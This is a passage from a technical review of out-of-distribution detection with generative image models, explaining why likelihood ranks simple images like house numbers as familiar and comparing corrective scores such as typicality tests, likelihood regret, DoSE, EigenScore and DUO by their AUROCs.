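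This explains why the failure happens in only one direction. A model trained on simple images can't give a high density to a large variety of complex ones, because a high density over a large volume adds up to a lot of probability. The model would then start generating complex images and have less probability left for its training data. But a model can give a high density to a small region of simple images using almost no probability.

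Dauncey and colleagues use a limit on how much neighboring pixel values differ to show that all the MNIST digits fit into a region that takes up 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of possible images. Even this region is far too large to account for the observed likelihoods. If a model spread all its probability evenly over the region, the density there would be 10¹¹⁶ times that of a uniform distribution over all possible images, whereas 2.96 bits per dimension for Fashion-MNIST corresponds to a factor of about 10¹¹⁹⁰. The digits must therefore occupy a much smaller region.

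Lu and colleagues' noise experiment also fits this account. Noise lets an image vary in every direction, so it would raise the intrinsic dimension of house numbers and remove their likelihood advantage while hardly changing their pixel variance. But intrinsic dimension only shows that a high density on simple OOD images is possible. Kamkari and colleagues admit that it would seem an unbelievable coincidence if a model's errors fell exactly on datasets it had never seen. They explain this with the finding that flows assign high likelihood to local features shared by many kinds of images, and they suspect that other generative models behave similarly.

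### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true together because they explain different things. Shared low-level features explain why a model trained on photographs gives some density to house numbers, and low intrinsic dimension explains how that density can be so high even when the model gives those images almost no total probability. If the data sources do not overlap, this density is a systematic estimation error. The entropy identity holds for any model with a finite KL term, whatever the cause of the failure. Coordinate dependence is a separate reason why density need not match what people mean by "unfamiliar".

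The real conflict is over whether the true distribution gives images of house numbers any density. The typical-set explanation and the perfect-model version of the entropy argument both require that it does. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject this, and Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap.

By the estimate above, house numbers would rank equally with CIFAR-10 photographs if they made up about 2⁻⁴³²⁰ of the source, or one image in 10¹³⁰⁰. Nobody could collect enough images to distinguish a share that small from zero.

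For the same reason, the dispute matters less in practice than it might seem to. If estimation error is to blame, a perfect model would solve the problem, but the error adds so little to the loss that ordinary training is unlikely to remove it. Models with different built-in constraints may do better. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point to flows that confine the data to a lower-dimensional surface. After training on Fashion-MNIST, these flows can correctly give MNIST a lower likelihood than Fashion-MNIST. The more common approach is to keep the trained model and change the score.

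## Scores that correct the likelihood

Many OOD scores keep the trained generative model but replace its raw likelihood with something else. Each adds an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data. Most of the scores below date from 2019 to 2024, and researchers usually tested them on models trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD data. Raw likelihood from a normalizing flow has an AUROC of only 0.06 to 0.08 on this pair, because simple images tend to get high likelihoods.

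### The typicality test

The smallest change is to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply this idea to a batch of M inputs at once:

T = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

H is the model's entropy, which they estimate as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out in-distribution data and choose the value of T that 99% of those batches stay below. The added assumption is that unfamiliar inputs have an unusually high or unusually low likelihood.

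Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose that in-distribution images average 3.5 bits per dimension with a standard deviation of 0.6, that OOD images average 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that both are normally distributed. For single images, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a lower threshold of about 1.95 and detects only 19% of the OOD images. For batches of ten, the averages vary less, so the lower threshold rises to about 3.01 and the test detects nearly every OOD batch.

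The published results follow the same pattern. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But the test requires every input in a batch to come from the same source. In the example above, a single OOD image among ten would shift the average by only 0.11, far too little to trigger the test.

For single images, the score is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average. Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.870 for this version on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, compared with 0.064 for raw likelihood from the same models.

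The test fails when unfamiliar inputs have ordinary likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CelebA faces and found that the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average likelihood of new faces was. Larger batches cannot help in this case because the averages do not differ.

### Ratios against a background model

Ren and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing the model with a second one that has learned only the general statistics of the data, such as how much of an image is empty background:

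LLR(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_background(x)

A low ratio of the main model's likelihood to the background model's likelihood suggests an OOD input. The background model is trained on copies of the training images in which some pixels have been randomly changed, which damages the objects but preserves much of the general appearance. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the ratio reflects the objects. The background model substitutes for the unknown OOD density in the density ratio behind Bishop's method.

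A ratio of two densities should also remove the dependence on coordinates, since a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Dauncey and colleagues point out that this method reintroduces the dependence, because it replaces pixels with uniformly random values, and whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates.

Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.912 or higher for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, depending on the version of their paper, but others could not reproduce this with different kinds of model. Morningstar and colleagues got 0.064 with Glow, no better than raw likelihood, and Xiao and colleagues got 0.265 with a VAE. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that autoregressive models may separate background from content in a way other models do not. Xiao and colleagues add that a VAE's short code smooths out the background detail that the comparison depends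 on.

### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, use an ordinary lossless image compressor instead of a background model. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size of the image in bits, divided by its number of values D. A higher score means a more suspicious image. A compressor implicitly assigns a probability of 2⁻ⁿ to an image that it stores in n bits, so the score is another likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general model of all images. It assumes that training gives the generative model a clear advantage over the compressor on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones.

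The following numbers are illustrative. They describe two images of CIFAR-10's size, scored by a model trained on CIFAR-10:

| | Photograph of a truck | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per dimension under the model | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Compressed size in bits per dimension | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Score after subtraction | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The house number has a higher likelihood than the truck, so raw likelihood ranks it as more familiar. But the compressor needs only 960 bytes for the house number, and the model would save 38 of them. The compressor needs 1,728 bytes for the truck, and the model would save 384. Subtracting the compressed size therefore makes the house number the more suspicious image.

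To test whether complexity drives likelihood, Serrà and colleagues started with random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single color. The likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the images became simpler. Compressed size alone detected SVHN about as badly as the likelihood did, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083.

Subtracting the compressed size raised the AUROC to 0.950 with FLIF, a modern compressor. The AUROC was 0.787 with the older PNG format and 0.974 with JPEG2000. These tests used CIFAR-10 images that the model had trained on as the in-distribution group, which probably inflates some of the results. With Glow and FLIF, new CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618 against the training images, while a detector unaffected by memorization would score 0.5. The 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may therefore be partly due to the images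 being new to the model rather than to their unfamiliar content.

Xiao and colleagues applied the correction to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. Using PNG, it detected SVHN well, with an AUROC of 0.912, but its AUROC on random noise was only 0.032, whereas raw likelihood detected the noise perfectly. They argue that because noise hardly compresses, its large file size outweighs its low likelihood.

Mismatched units could also be responsible. Uniformly random 8-bit values take at least 8 bits each on average under any model, but Xiao and colleagues report 5.98 bits per dimension for noise under this VAE. Their text gives the gap between this figure and CIFAR-10's in nats, so the figure itself may be in nats, which would make it a plausible 8.6 bits. Combining a likelihood in nats with a file size in bits would make noise look too familiar. Serrà and colleagues detected noise perfectly with Glow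 and PixelCNN++.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed their own score for VAEs. Likelihood regret measures how much the likelihood bound improves when they replace the distribution over codes that the encoder proposes with the best one for that input:

LR(x) = max_q L(x; q) − L(x; q_encoder)

L is the bound. The decoder, which turns codes back into images, stays fixed. The encoder was trained on familiar kinds of images, so optimization should improve its codes for them only slightly. For an unfamiliar image, the encoder's initial code may be poor and the improvement large.

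In the earlier example with two possible codes, the poor encoder's bound corresponded to a likelihood of 0.04 instead of the true 0.05, so its regret is ln(0.05/0.04), or about 0.22. An encoder that gave the correct probabilities would have zero regret whatever the likelihood of the input, so the score depends on the encoder's mistakes and not directly on how probable the input is.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, likelihood regret raised the AUROC from 0.161 to 0.876. Optimizing the decoder as well as the encoder reduced the AUROC to 0.195, because adjusting both lets the model fit almost any single image. Scoring an image took less than 0.3 seconds on average, but it requires several optimization steps. In this form, the method works only with VAEs.

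The result may not generalize well. In *Resultant*, Li and colleagues later measured an AUROC of 0.855 for likelihood regret when they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, close to the original result. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, which contains similar photographs, the AUROC fell to 0.349.

### Density of states

Morningstar and colleagues extend the typicality idea from one number to several. Their density of states estimator, DoSE, computes a few statistics of each input from the trained model and checks how common those values are among the training data:

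DoSE(x) = Σ log q_d(T_d(x))

T_d is the d-th statistic, and q_d is its density, estimated by placing a small bump at each training value and adding the bumps together. A low total over all d means that the input's statistics are unusual. Another version scores all the statistics together with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values.

For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two components, the density of the noise code and the volume term. Splitting the likelihood helps when differences in the components cancel out in the total. For example, if the components are typically 2 and 1 for familiar images but 1 and 2 for unfamiliar ones, both totals are 3. Neither likelihood nor the typicality test can then separate the groups, but either component can.

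DoSE also outperformed the typicality test on the CelebA model where that test had failed. On single CIFAR-10 images, the typicality score had an AUROC of 0.634, while DoSE reached 0.861 with kernel density estimation and 0.949 with the support vector machine. On the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, the two versions reached 0.973 and 0.955 respectively.

DoSE assumes that the chosen statistics capture how unfamiliar inputs differ. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, these statistics contained little information about image content. The version of DoSE that uses kernel density estimation had an AUROC of only 0.569 for CIFAR-100 and 0.533 for upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs.

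### Likelihood with intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues turn their geometric explanation of the failure into a detector. If a model gives an image a high density but almost no probability to the region around it, the image should have a low local intrinsic dimension under the model. Their rule is therefore to flag an input if

log p(x) < a or LID(x) < b

where LID is the local intrinsic dimension, and a and b are thresholds. An image passes only if both its likelihood and its dimension are high enough.

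For a flow, the estimated dimension is the number of singular values of its matrix of derivatives that exceed a cutoff. These values measure how far the image moves when the noise code changes slightly in each direction. For a diffusion model, a similar calculation uses the directions in which the model would remove slight noise. No single cutoff worked well for every dataset, so the cutoff is chosen to match a simpler estimate of dimension on the training data, which requires no OOD examples.

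On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the rule raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for a flow model and from 0.064 to 0.944 for a diffusion model. The same models did worse on CelebA faces, with AUROCs of 0.655 and 0.648.

These AUROCs are calculated differently from ordinary ones because the detector has two thresholds. For each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues use the pair of thresholds that catches the most OOD inputs in the test. An engineer who allows 5% false alarms would have to decide in advance how to divide them between the two thresholds, and the best division depends on which OOD inputs arrive. Detecting house numbers requires a strict dimension threshold, while detecting random noise requires a strict likelihood threshold.

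This method of evaluation also guarantees that the combined detector never scores below raw likelihood, because setting b low enough turns off the dimension condition and leaves the plain likelihood detector. The result is better understood as an upper limit on what the two measurements can achieve with this rule, although Kamkari and colleagues consider it directly comparable with an ordinary AUROC.

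### Layer-wise gradient norms

The last of these scores measures how strongly an input would change the model if training continued on it. Dauncey and colleagues expect the change to be small for familiar inputs, since training has already adjusted the parameters to them. For each layer j, with parameters θ_j, they compute the squared size of the gradient of the log-likelihood:

f_j(x) = ‖∇_θj log p(x)‖²

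They then fit a normal distribution to the logarithm of f_j on held-out in-distribution data, with mean μ_j and variance σ_j², and add up the results over all layers:

S(x) = −Σ log N(log f_j(x); μ_j, σ_j²)

A high score means that the gradients are unusually large or small, so the score is in effect a typicality test on their size.

The layers need separate treatment because their gradients differ in size by orders of magnitude, and a single total would mostly reflect the largest. A more principled method would rescale the gradients with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how they vary and depend on one another. For a Glow model with 44 million parameters, storing that matrix would take about 7,700 terabytes. The simpler score instead assumes that the layers are independent, although neighboring layers are strongly correlated.

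Gradients with respect to the model's parameters have an advantage over raw density because they do not depend on the coordinates of the data. Changing coordinates adds a term to the log-density that depends on the input but not on the parameters, so the term disappears from the gradient.

Dauncey and colleagues compared this gradient score with the typicality test on all 20 pairings of five image datasets. With Glow and single images, the gradient score did better on 17 pairings, though only slightly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where its AUROC was 0.875 and typicality's was 0.860. With diffusion models, using only the final denoising step, each score did better on ten pairings. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.557 and typicality had 0.901.

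In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) tested whether the gradient score needs a fully trained model. They applied it to Glow models at different stages of training, and partly trained models mostly matched or outperformed fully trained ones. They suggest that the gap in gradient sizes between familiar and unfamiliar images is often wide enough to tell them apart early in training. On simpler datasets, further training can shrink the gap until the two groups overlap.

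The result fits earlier evidence that a better density model can be a worse detector. It also complicates Dauncey and colleagues' suggestion that detection depends mainly on how well the model captures its dataset. They based that suggestion on poor results from a VAE that generated low-quality images.

### Performance on easier pairs

A score designed to fix likelihood's failures can do worse than likelihood where likelihood already works. The table shows AUROCs for detecting SVHN with models trained on CIFAR-10, and the reverse. Scores within each group come from the same study and use the same kind of model, so they can be compared more reliably than scores from different groups.

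| Study and model | Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN as OOD | Trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar and colleagues, Glow | Raw likelihood | 0.064 | 0.990 |
| | Typicality, single images | 0.870 | 0.970 |
| | Background-model ratio | 0.064 | 0.819 |
| | DoSE, with bumps | 0.973 | 0.988 |
| Kamkari and colleagues, flow | Raw likelihood | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| | Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.771 |
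| | Background-model ratio | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| | Likelihood with intrinsic dimension | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| Li and colleagues, VAE | Raw likelihood | 0.249 | 0.999 |
| | Complexity correction, PNG | 0.757 | 0.993 |
| | Background-model ratio | 0.298 | 0.979 |
| | Likelihood regret | 0.855 | 0.948 |
| | *Resultant* | 0.945 | 0.999 |

When the models were trained on SVHN, none of the scores beat raw likelihood, and some did much worse. The complexity correction lost more than 20 percentage points with the flow but less than one with the VAE. The worst result in the *Resultant* comparison was 0.347, from a score that compares different levels of codes in a hierarchical VAE trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. The same score reached 0.942 when the training and test datasets were swapped.

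The complexity correction can worsen detection when a model trained on house numbers is tested on photographs. The model gives photographs a low likelihood partly because they are more complex than house numbers, and subtracting the compressed size removes some of this evidence. Kamkari and colleagues conclude that the correction and the background-model ratio "overfit" to the well-known failures, since researchers often leave the easy pairs out of their comparisons.

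In *Resultant*, Li and colleagues argue that a new score should always do at least as well as raw likelihood. Their method corrects a VAE's likelihood by replacing the standard normal distribution over codes with one fitted to the codes of the training data. It also adds a complexity term penalizing images that are simpler or more complex than the training average, so complex OOD images no longer benefit from the correction.

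The combined score matched or beat raw likelihood on all ten pairs in their main comparison. Their formal criterion is weaker evidence than these results because it compares differences between average scores. Doubling the log-likelihood would double that difference without changing how the detector ranks any input.

On these tests, DoSE, the intrinsic-dimension rule and *Resultant* outperformed the earlier corrections. Recent label-free work, such as Barkley et al. (2026), uses features from large pretrained models instead of likelihood.

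### Hidden tuning on outliers

All these scores can be fitted without OOD examples or class labels, but their design may still depend on knowledge of the outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues considered estimating the entropy in their typicality test from either the model's own samples or the training data. They chose the training data because it gave markedly better OOD detection in preliminary experiments, so OOD images influenced the design of the test even though it is fitted without them.

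The background-model ratio requires choosing how many pixels to change. Morningstar and colleagues changed 15% of them, the middle of the range that had worked for Ren and colleagues. Researchers cannot identify the best rate from in-distribution data alone, because the aim is to cancel whatever the unfamiliar inputs share with the training data.

The choice of compressor can decide the result. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, Serrà and colleagues detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.493 using JPEG2000, 0.841 using PNG and 0.997 using FLIF. Picking FLIF because of these results would be tuning on outliers. To avoid this, they also describe using whichever compressor makes each image smallest. That was almost always FLIF, so their main results do not depend on choosing it by its AUROC. Even so, the idea of correcting for complexity came from knowing that the troublesome datasets were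 simple.

Diffusion models also require choosing a noise level. Dauncey and colleagues chose the final step mainly because computing the full bound took about a minute per image. When they compared steps, those with less noise were more useful for detection. Choosing the noise level from such a comparison uses OOD data, as does stopping training when a model's AUROC on SVHN peaks. Fixing the noise level or the amount of training in advance avoids this problem.

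The choice of test pairs can mislead readers even when the method uses no OOD data. Dauncey and colleagues warn that reporting results selectively, or tuning to particular OOD datasets, can make a method look better than it is, so they reported every pairing of their five datasets.

Image preparation also varies between studies and can change the results. For flows trained on CIFAR-10, raw likelihood detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.914 in Morningstar et al., 0.621 in Serrà et al. and 0.391 in Kamkari et al., who used a simplified, cropped version of the faces. A new score could appear to beat an old one by a wide margin just because the two papers resized or cropped the images differently.

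Serrà and colleagues' comparison of AUROCs appears to include a number that is not an AUROC. It lists Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test at 0.420 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which matches the 42% of two-image batches that the test flagged at a fixed threshold. In the same paper, Serrà and colleagues' own two-sided likelihood score, which is nearly the same as the typicality score for single images, reached 0.845.

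## Detection with diffusion models and with learned features

The corrections to likelihood all start from the probability that a model assigns to an input. Diffusion models can also be used to detect OOD inputs through their repairs of damaged images and their internal activations. Other methods still estimate a density, but over the features of a pretrained network instead of over pixels.

### Restoring a damaged input

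Reconstruction-based detection corrupts an input, restores it with a model trained on in-distribution data, and measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the restored input and the original. The model has only learned to restore in-distribution inputs, so the error should be larger for out-of-distribution ones.

Early detectors based on reconstruction used autoencoders, which rebuild an image from a short code. The length of the code is hard to choose, because a model rebuilds even familiar images badly if the code is too short and rebuilds unfamiliar images well if it is too long. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) replaces the code with noise. Noise also removes information, but its amount can vary after training, so a single diffusion model can test images at many noise levels.

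Their detector adds noise to the image at 100 levels, from very little to almost complete, and restores each noisy version. It compares each restoration with the original using the average squared difference between pixel values and LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that compares the activations of an image network. The detector then standardizes all 200 measurements against held-out in-distribution images and averages them. Restoring an image from the first level takes one pass through the diffusion model, from the second level two, and so on up to 100, for a total of 5,050 passes per image.

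Trained on CIFAR-10, this method detected SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.032 for an ordinary autoencoder. It did worse on CelebA faces (0.685) and upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs (0.632). It detected mirrored photographs no better than chance, which is arguably correct, since a mirrored photograph of a truck is still a familiar kind of picture.

Later papers got very different results when they ran the method on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.390, and *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.944. The range from 0.390 to 0.979 for one method is wider than most of the differences these papers report between methods.

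The other common way to damage an image is to cover part of it. LMD, the detector in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (2023), masks parts of the image, has a diffusion model fill them in, and measures the distance between the result and the original with LPIPS. It repeats this with different masks and random fillings. Mask size involves a tradeoff similar to that of an autoencoder's code length. If the mask covers the whole image, the restoration doesn't depend on the original, and if it is tiny, the model can restore any image well.

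*Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) finds that LMD works mostly when the training data are highly specialized, such as human faces. This is probably because a model trained on faces fills any gap with part of a face, while a model trained on varied photographs has learned many plausible ways to fill it. The paper's own method compares the deep-network features of the original and restored images, because the two images can look alike but have different features.

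### When unfamiliar inputs are easier to restore

Reconstruction error is useful only if OOD inputs are harder to restore than in-distribution inputs. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that they can be easier to restore, even with a perfect denoiser. The denoiser with the lowest average squared error returns the mean of the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability.

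Their example uses two parallel sheets of in-distribution data, with the OOD data halfway between them. In a one-dimensional version, in-distribution inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and every OOD input is 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the denoiser usually can't distinguish noisy inputs that started as −1 from those that started as 1, so it returns something near 0. The average squared error is about 0.80 for in-distribution inputs and only 0.17 for OOD inputs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the denoiser can usually distinguish the two, and the error is 0.07 for in-distribution inputs and 0.64 for OOD inputs. The OOD error is then larger, as the detector requires.

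Javid and colleagues give a general formula for the difference between the average errors:

error on OOD data − error on in-distribution data = (V_out − V_in) + M

V_out is the error of the best denoiser for OOD data on that data, and V_in is the same for in-distribution data. M is the extra error from using the in-distribution denoiser on OOD data, and is never negative. In the example with heavy noise, V_out is 0 because the best denoiser for OOD data always returns 0. V_in is 0.80 and M is 0.17, so the difference in error, V_out + M − V_in, is −0.63.

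This formula has the same structure as the entropy identity for likelihood. In both, lower complexity can outweigh the penalty for unfamiliarity, so simple OOD data can score better than in-distribution data. To measure the two effects on real images, Javid and colleagues compared denoisers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The penalty for unfamiliarity offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage that SVHN images had from being easier to denoise.

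This is consistent with the high AUROC that Graham and colleagues report on the same pair, because their score combines many noise levels and includes visual similarity. When they used only the squared pixel error from a single noise level, the AUROC was 0.378.

### DiffPath and the route to noise

Three newer detectors use information from the denoising process that reconstruction error leaves out. The first, DiffPath, is also meant to avoid training a new diffusion model for every task. Heng and colleagues use one existing model to turn each image into noise along the smooth probability-flow path in ten steps. At each step, they record the model's noise prediction and how quickly it is changing. These roughly describe how fast the image moves along the path and how much the path bends.

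They sum each of the two quantities, its square and its cube over all pixels and steps, which gives six numbers per image. They fit a mixture of normal distributions to these numbers for the in-distribution training images, and flag images whose numbers have a low density under the mixture. A new task requires only fitting a new mixture.

The plain sums and cubes keep information about sign. A simpler version of DiffPath, which used only the overall size of the changes, could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives (AUROC 0.500). The six-number version reached 0.994.

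Over 12 pairs of datasets, DiffPath averaged an AUROC of 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA faces, 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet, and 0.501 with an untrained network. The face model's advantage came mainly from tests that involved faces, so a single model still benefits from training on the relevant kind of image. Neither trained model separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 well, with AUROCs of 0.590 and 0.580.

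Heng and colleagues also found a resizing error that can make such tests look much too easy. Their ImageNet model takes 64×64-pixel images. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to that size blurs them, while shrinking CelebA images does not, and the detector separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.999. When they first shrank the CelebA images to CIFAR-10's size and then enlarged both, the AUROC fell to 0.502, because the detector had been responding to the blur. Correct resizing lowered the average AUROC over the 12 pairs from 0.942 to 0.850.

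### EigenScore and the spread of possible originals

EigenScore measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, and the posterior covariance describes how they vary:

Cov(x | x_t) = σ_t² ∇D(x_t)

Here x_t is the noisy image, σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise, and ∇D describes how the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. The eigenvalues of the covariance are the variances along its main directions. Shoushtari and colleagues add up the largest few eigenvalues at several noise levels, after standardizing each level against in-distribution data.

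In the example with −1, 1 and 0, the posterior variance at the higher noise level averages 0.83 for the OOD inputs and 0.80 for the in-distribution inputs. At the lower level, the averages are 0.36 and 0.07. The OOD inputs have the higher variance at both levels, even though the order of the reconstruction errors reverses. A noisy version of 0 usually lies between −1 and 1, where the posterior probability is split most evenly between those two values.

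Shoushtari and colleagues argue more generally that a denoiser must have a larger average error on OOD inputs, but their inequality doesn't establish this. It compares two denoisers on the same OOD data, while a detector compares one denoiser's errors on OOD and in-distribution data. The formula from *DUO* includes the missing term, V_out − V_in.

The experiments support the method better than this argument does. Over 12 pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, EigenScore averaged 0.869. In a comparison with fixed settings, the eigenvalues averaged 0.834 and reconstruction error 0.652. The largest eigenvalue alone scored 0.840, slightly better than the top three. Computing eigenvalues is slow because the method finds the main directions by repeatedly making slight changes to the noisy image and rerunning the denoiser.

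### DUO and the sensitivity of internal features

DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly one of the denoiser's intermediate layers responds to small changes in a noisy image. Javid and colleagues nudge the image forward and backward along 32 random directions, record how the layer's activations change, and add up the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these changes. The layer can respond strongly even if later layers cancel the response before it reaches the output.

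The detector standardizes both measurements and combines them:

S(x) = γ z_R(x) + (1 − γ) z_J(x)

Here z_R is the reconstruction error, z_J is the sensitivity, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Javid and colleagues choose all the settings using in-distribution data. To choose the layer, for instance, they rotate and flip images from this data and pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates these copies from the originals. This assumes that a layer that responds to rotations and flips will also respond to unfamiliar inputs.

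The table shows their comparison of accuracy and running time. The AUROCs are averages over the same 12 pairs that *EigenScore* used, and the times are for one image on an A100 graphics processor.

| Detector | Measurement | Passes per image | Seconds per image | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | Error after masking | 10,000 | 190.85 | 0.771 |
| Method of Graham and colleagues | Error after adding noise | 350 | 3.62 | 0.817 |
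| DiffPath | Speed and bending of the path to noise | 10 | 0.29 | 0.784 |
| EigenScore | Spread of possible originals | 7,000 | 9.48 | 0.838 |
| DUO | Error and internal sensitivity | 197 | 0.28 | 0.897 |

DUO needs far more passes than DiffPath but takes about as long, because it can run them in parallel while DiffPath has to take its ten steps in order. Of DUO's 197 passes, 192 are for the nudges, which go both ways along 32 directions at each of three noise levels.

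DUO leads EigenScore by about six percentage points in this comparison, but by about three if EigenScore's own published average of 0.869 is used. Most of the discrepancy comes from the pair with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CelebA as OOD, where EigenScore's AUROC is 0.700 in its own paper and 0.427 in the newer one. The lower figure is close to the 0.448 that Shoushtari and colleagues got with fixed settings. For their main results, they tuned the number of noise levels and the averaging method on a validation set. The larger lead is therefore a fair estimate against an untuned EigenScore. Shoushtari is an author of both papers, which makes a careless rerun less likely.

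The same issue affects the near-OOD results. Javid and colleagues report averages of 0.835 for DUO and 0.794 for EigenScore on tests with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The EigenScore paper reports an average of 0.849 for its method on tests between these datasets. DUO's advantage is clearer on larger images. With a model trained on 256×256-pixel images of faces and tested on animal faces and microscope images, DUO averaged 0.999, compared with 0.826 for the best competitor.

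DUO's performance also varies between datasets. Its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 0.876 when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, but only 0.657 with the datasets swapped. When the model was trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for CelebA faces was 0.544, close to chance. DUO also needs a diffusion model trained on the in-distribution data, which is expensive for a company that only wants to check the inputs to some other system.

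### Likelihood over features

Two photographs of the same kind of object may have very different pixels but similar features in a pretrained network. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood fails on images because pixels emphasize properties such as color and texture, and that it works when computed on features that group images by content.

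One method runs each in-distribution image through a pretrained encoder whose weights stay fixed, and trains a small diffusion model on the resulting features. For a new image, it computes the likelihood of the features with the probability-flow equation and flags the image as out-of-distribution if the likelihood is low. The diffusion model trains in about 12 minutes on a consumer graphics card and scores 1,500 feature vectors a second.

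They compared this with two other label-free scores. The nearest-neighbor score is the distance to the 50th-nearest training example. The residual score measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most. The first three rows of the table give average AUROCs for detecting four OOD datasets with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The last three rows are for detecting tumors in microscope images of tissue, using only tumor-free images for fitting.

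| Encoder and task | Nearest neighbors | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ImageNet | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |
| DINO, tumors | 0.608 | 0.611 | 0.613 |
| Pathology-SSL, tumors | 0.853 | 0.758 | 0.815 |
| Uni, tumors | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.894 |

All of these encoders learned without class labels. The first three learned from general image collections, and Pathology-SSL and Uni from tissue images. Switching encoders usually changed the AUROC much more than switching scores. The diffusion likelihood was the best score with DINOv2 and Uni, but only by a fraction of a percentage point.

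It had a clearer lead with one encoder trained on labeled images, averaging 0.952 against 0.929 for the next-best label-free score. With each of five other encoders trained on labels, it did worse than nearest neighbors. Detectors that use these encoders are also only partly label-free, because the encoders learned from labels.

With DINOv2 features, diffusion models that fitted the in-distribution data better were also better detectors. Ding and colleagues contrast this with the earlier finding that a better fit to pixels could mean worse detection. Using features does not always remove that problem, since Li and colleagues also found it with a Gaussian mixture fitted to an ImageNet classifier's features.

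Järve and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on features taken from small classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the model's likelihood detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.869. In the comparison by Heng and colleagues, a diffusion model's likelihood over pixels reached only 0.521 on this pair. Performance over features still depended on the training dataset, and the AUROC fell to 0.731 when the two datasets were swapped.

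### One Gaussian against a diffusion model

If the encoder matters more than the density model, a simple density model may be enough. Barkley and colleagues tested this on 59 pairs of a pretrained network and a detection task, 51 with images and eight with text. They kept each network frozen and compared two detectors fitted to its features without labels.

The first detector fits a single normal (Gaussian) distribution to all the training features. Its OOD score is the label-free Mahalanobis distance:

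M(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the feature vector of the input, μ is the mean of all the training features, and Σ is their covariance, with a small constant added to its diagonal so that it can be inverted.

The second detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the same features. From this model it computes the ratio

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

The score, s(z), is the gradient of the log-density. The curvature, κ(z), measures how quickly the log-density bends downward around z, summed over all directions. For features that follow the training distribution, the squared score and the curvature have the same average. ReSCOPED estimates how common each value of T is among the training features and flags inputs with unusual values.

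A standard normal distribution in 2,560 dimensions shows how the two detectors differ. At a point z, the score is −z and the curvature is 2,560, so T is the squared distance from the center divided by 2,560. For nearly all samples, T is within about 0.1 of 1. T is 0 at the center and 4 at twice the usual distance. ReSCOPED would flag both points, while the Mahalanobis detector would flag only the distant one because it ranks the center as the most typical point.

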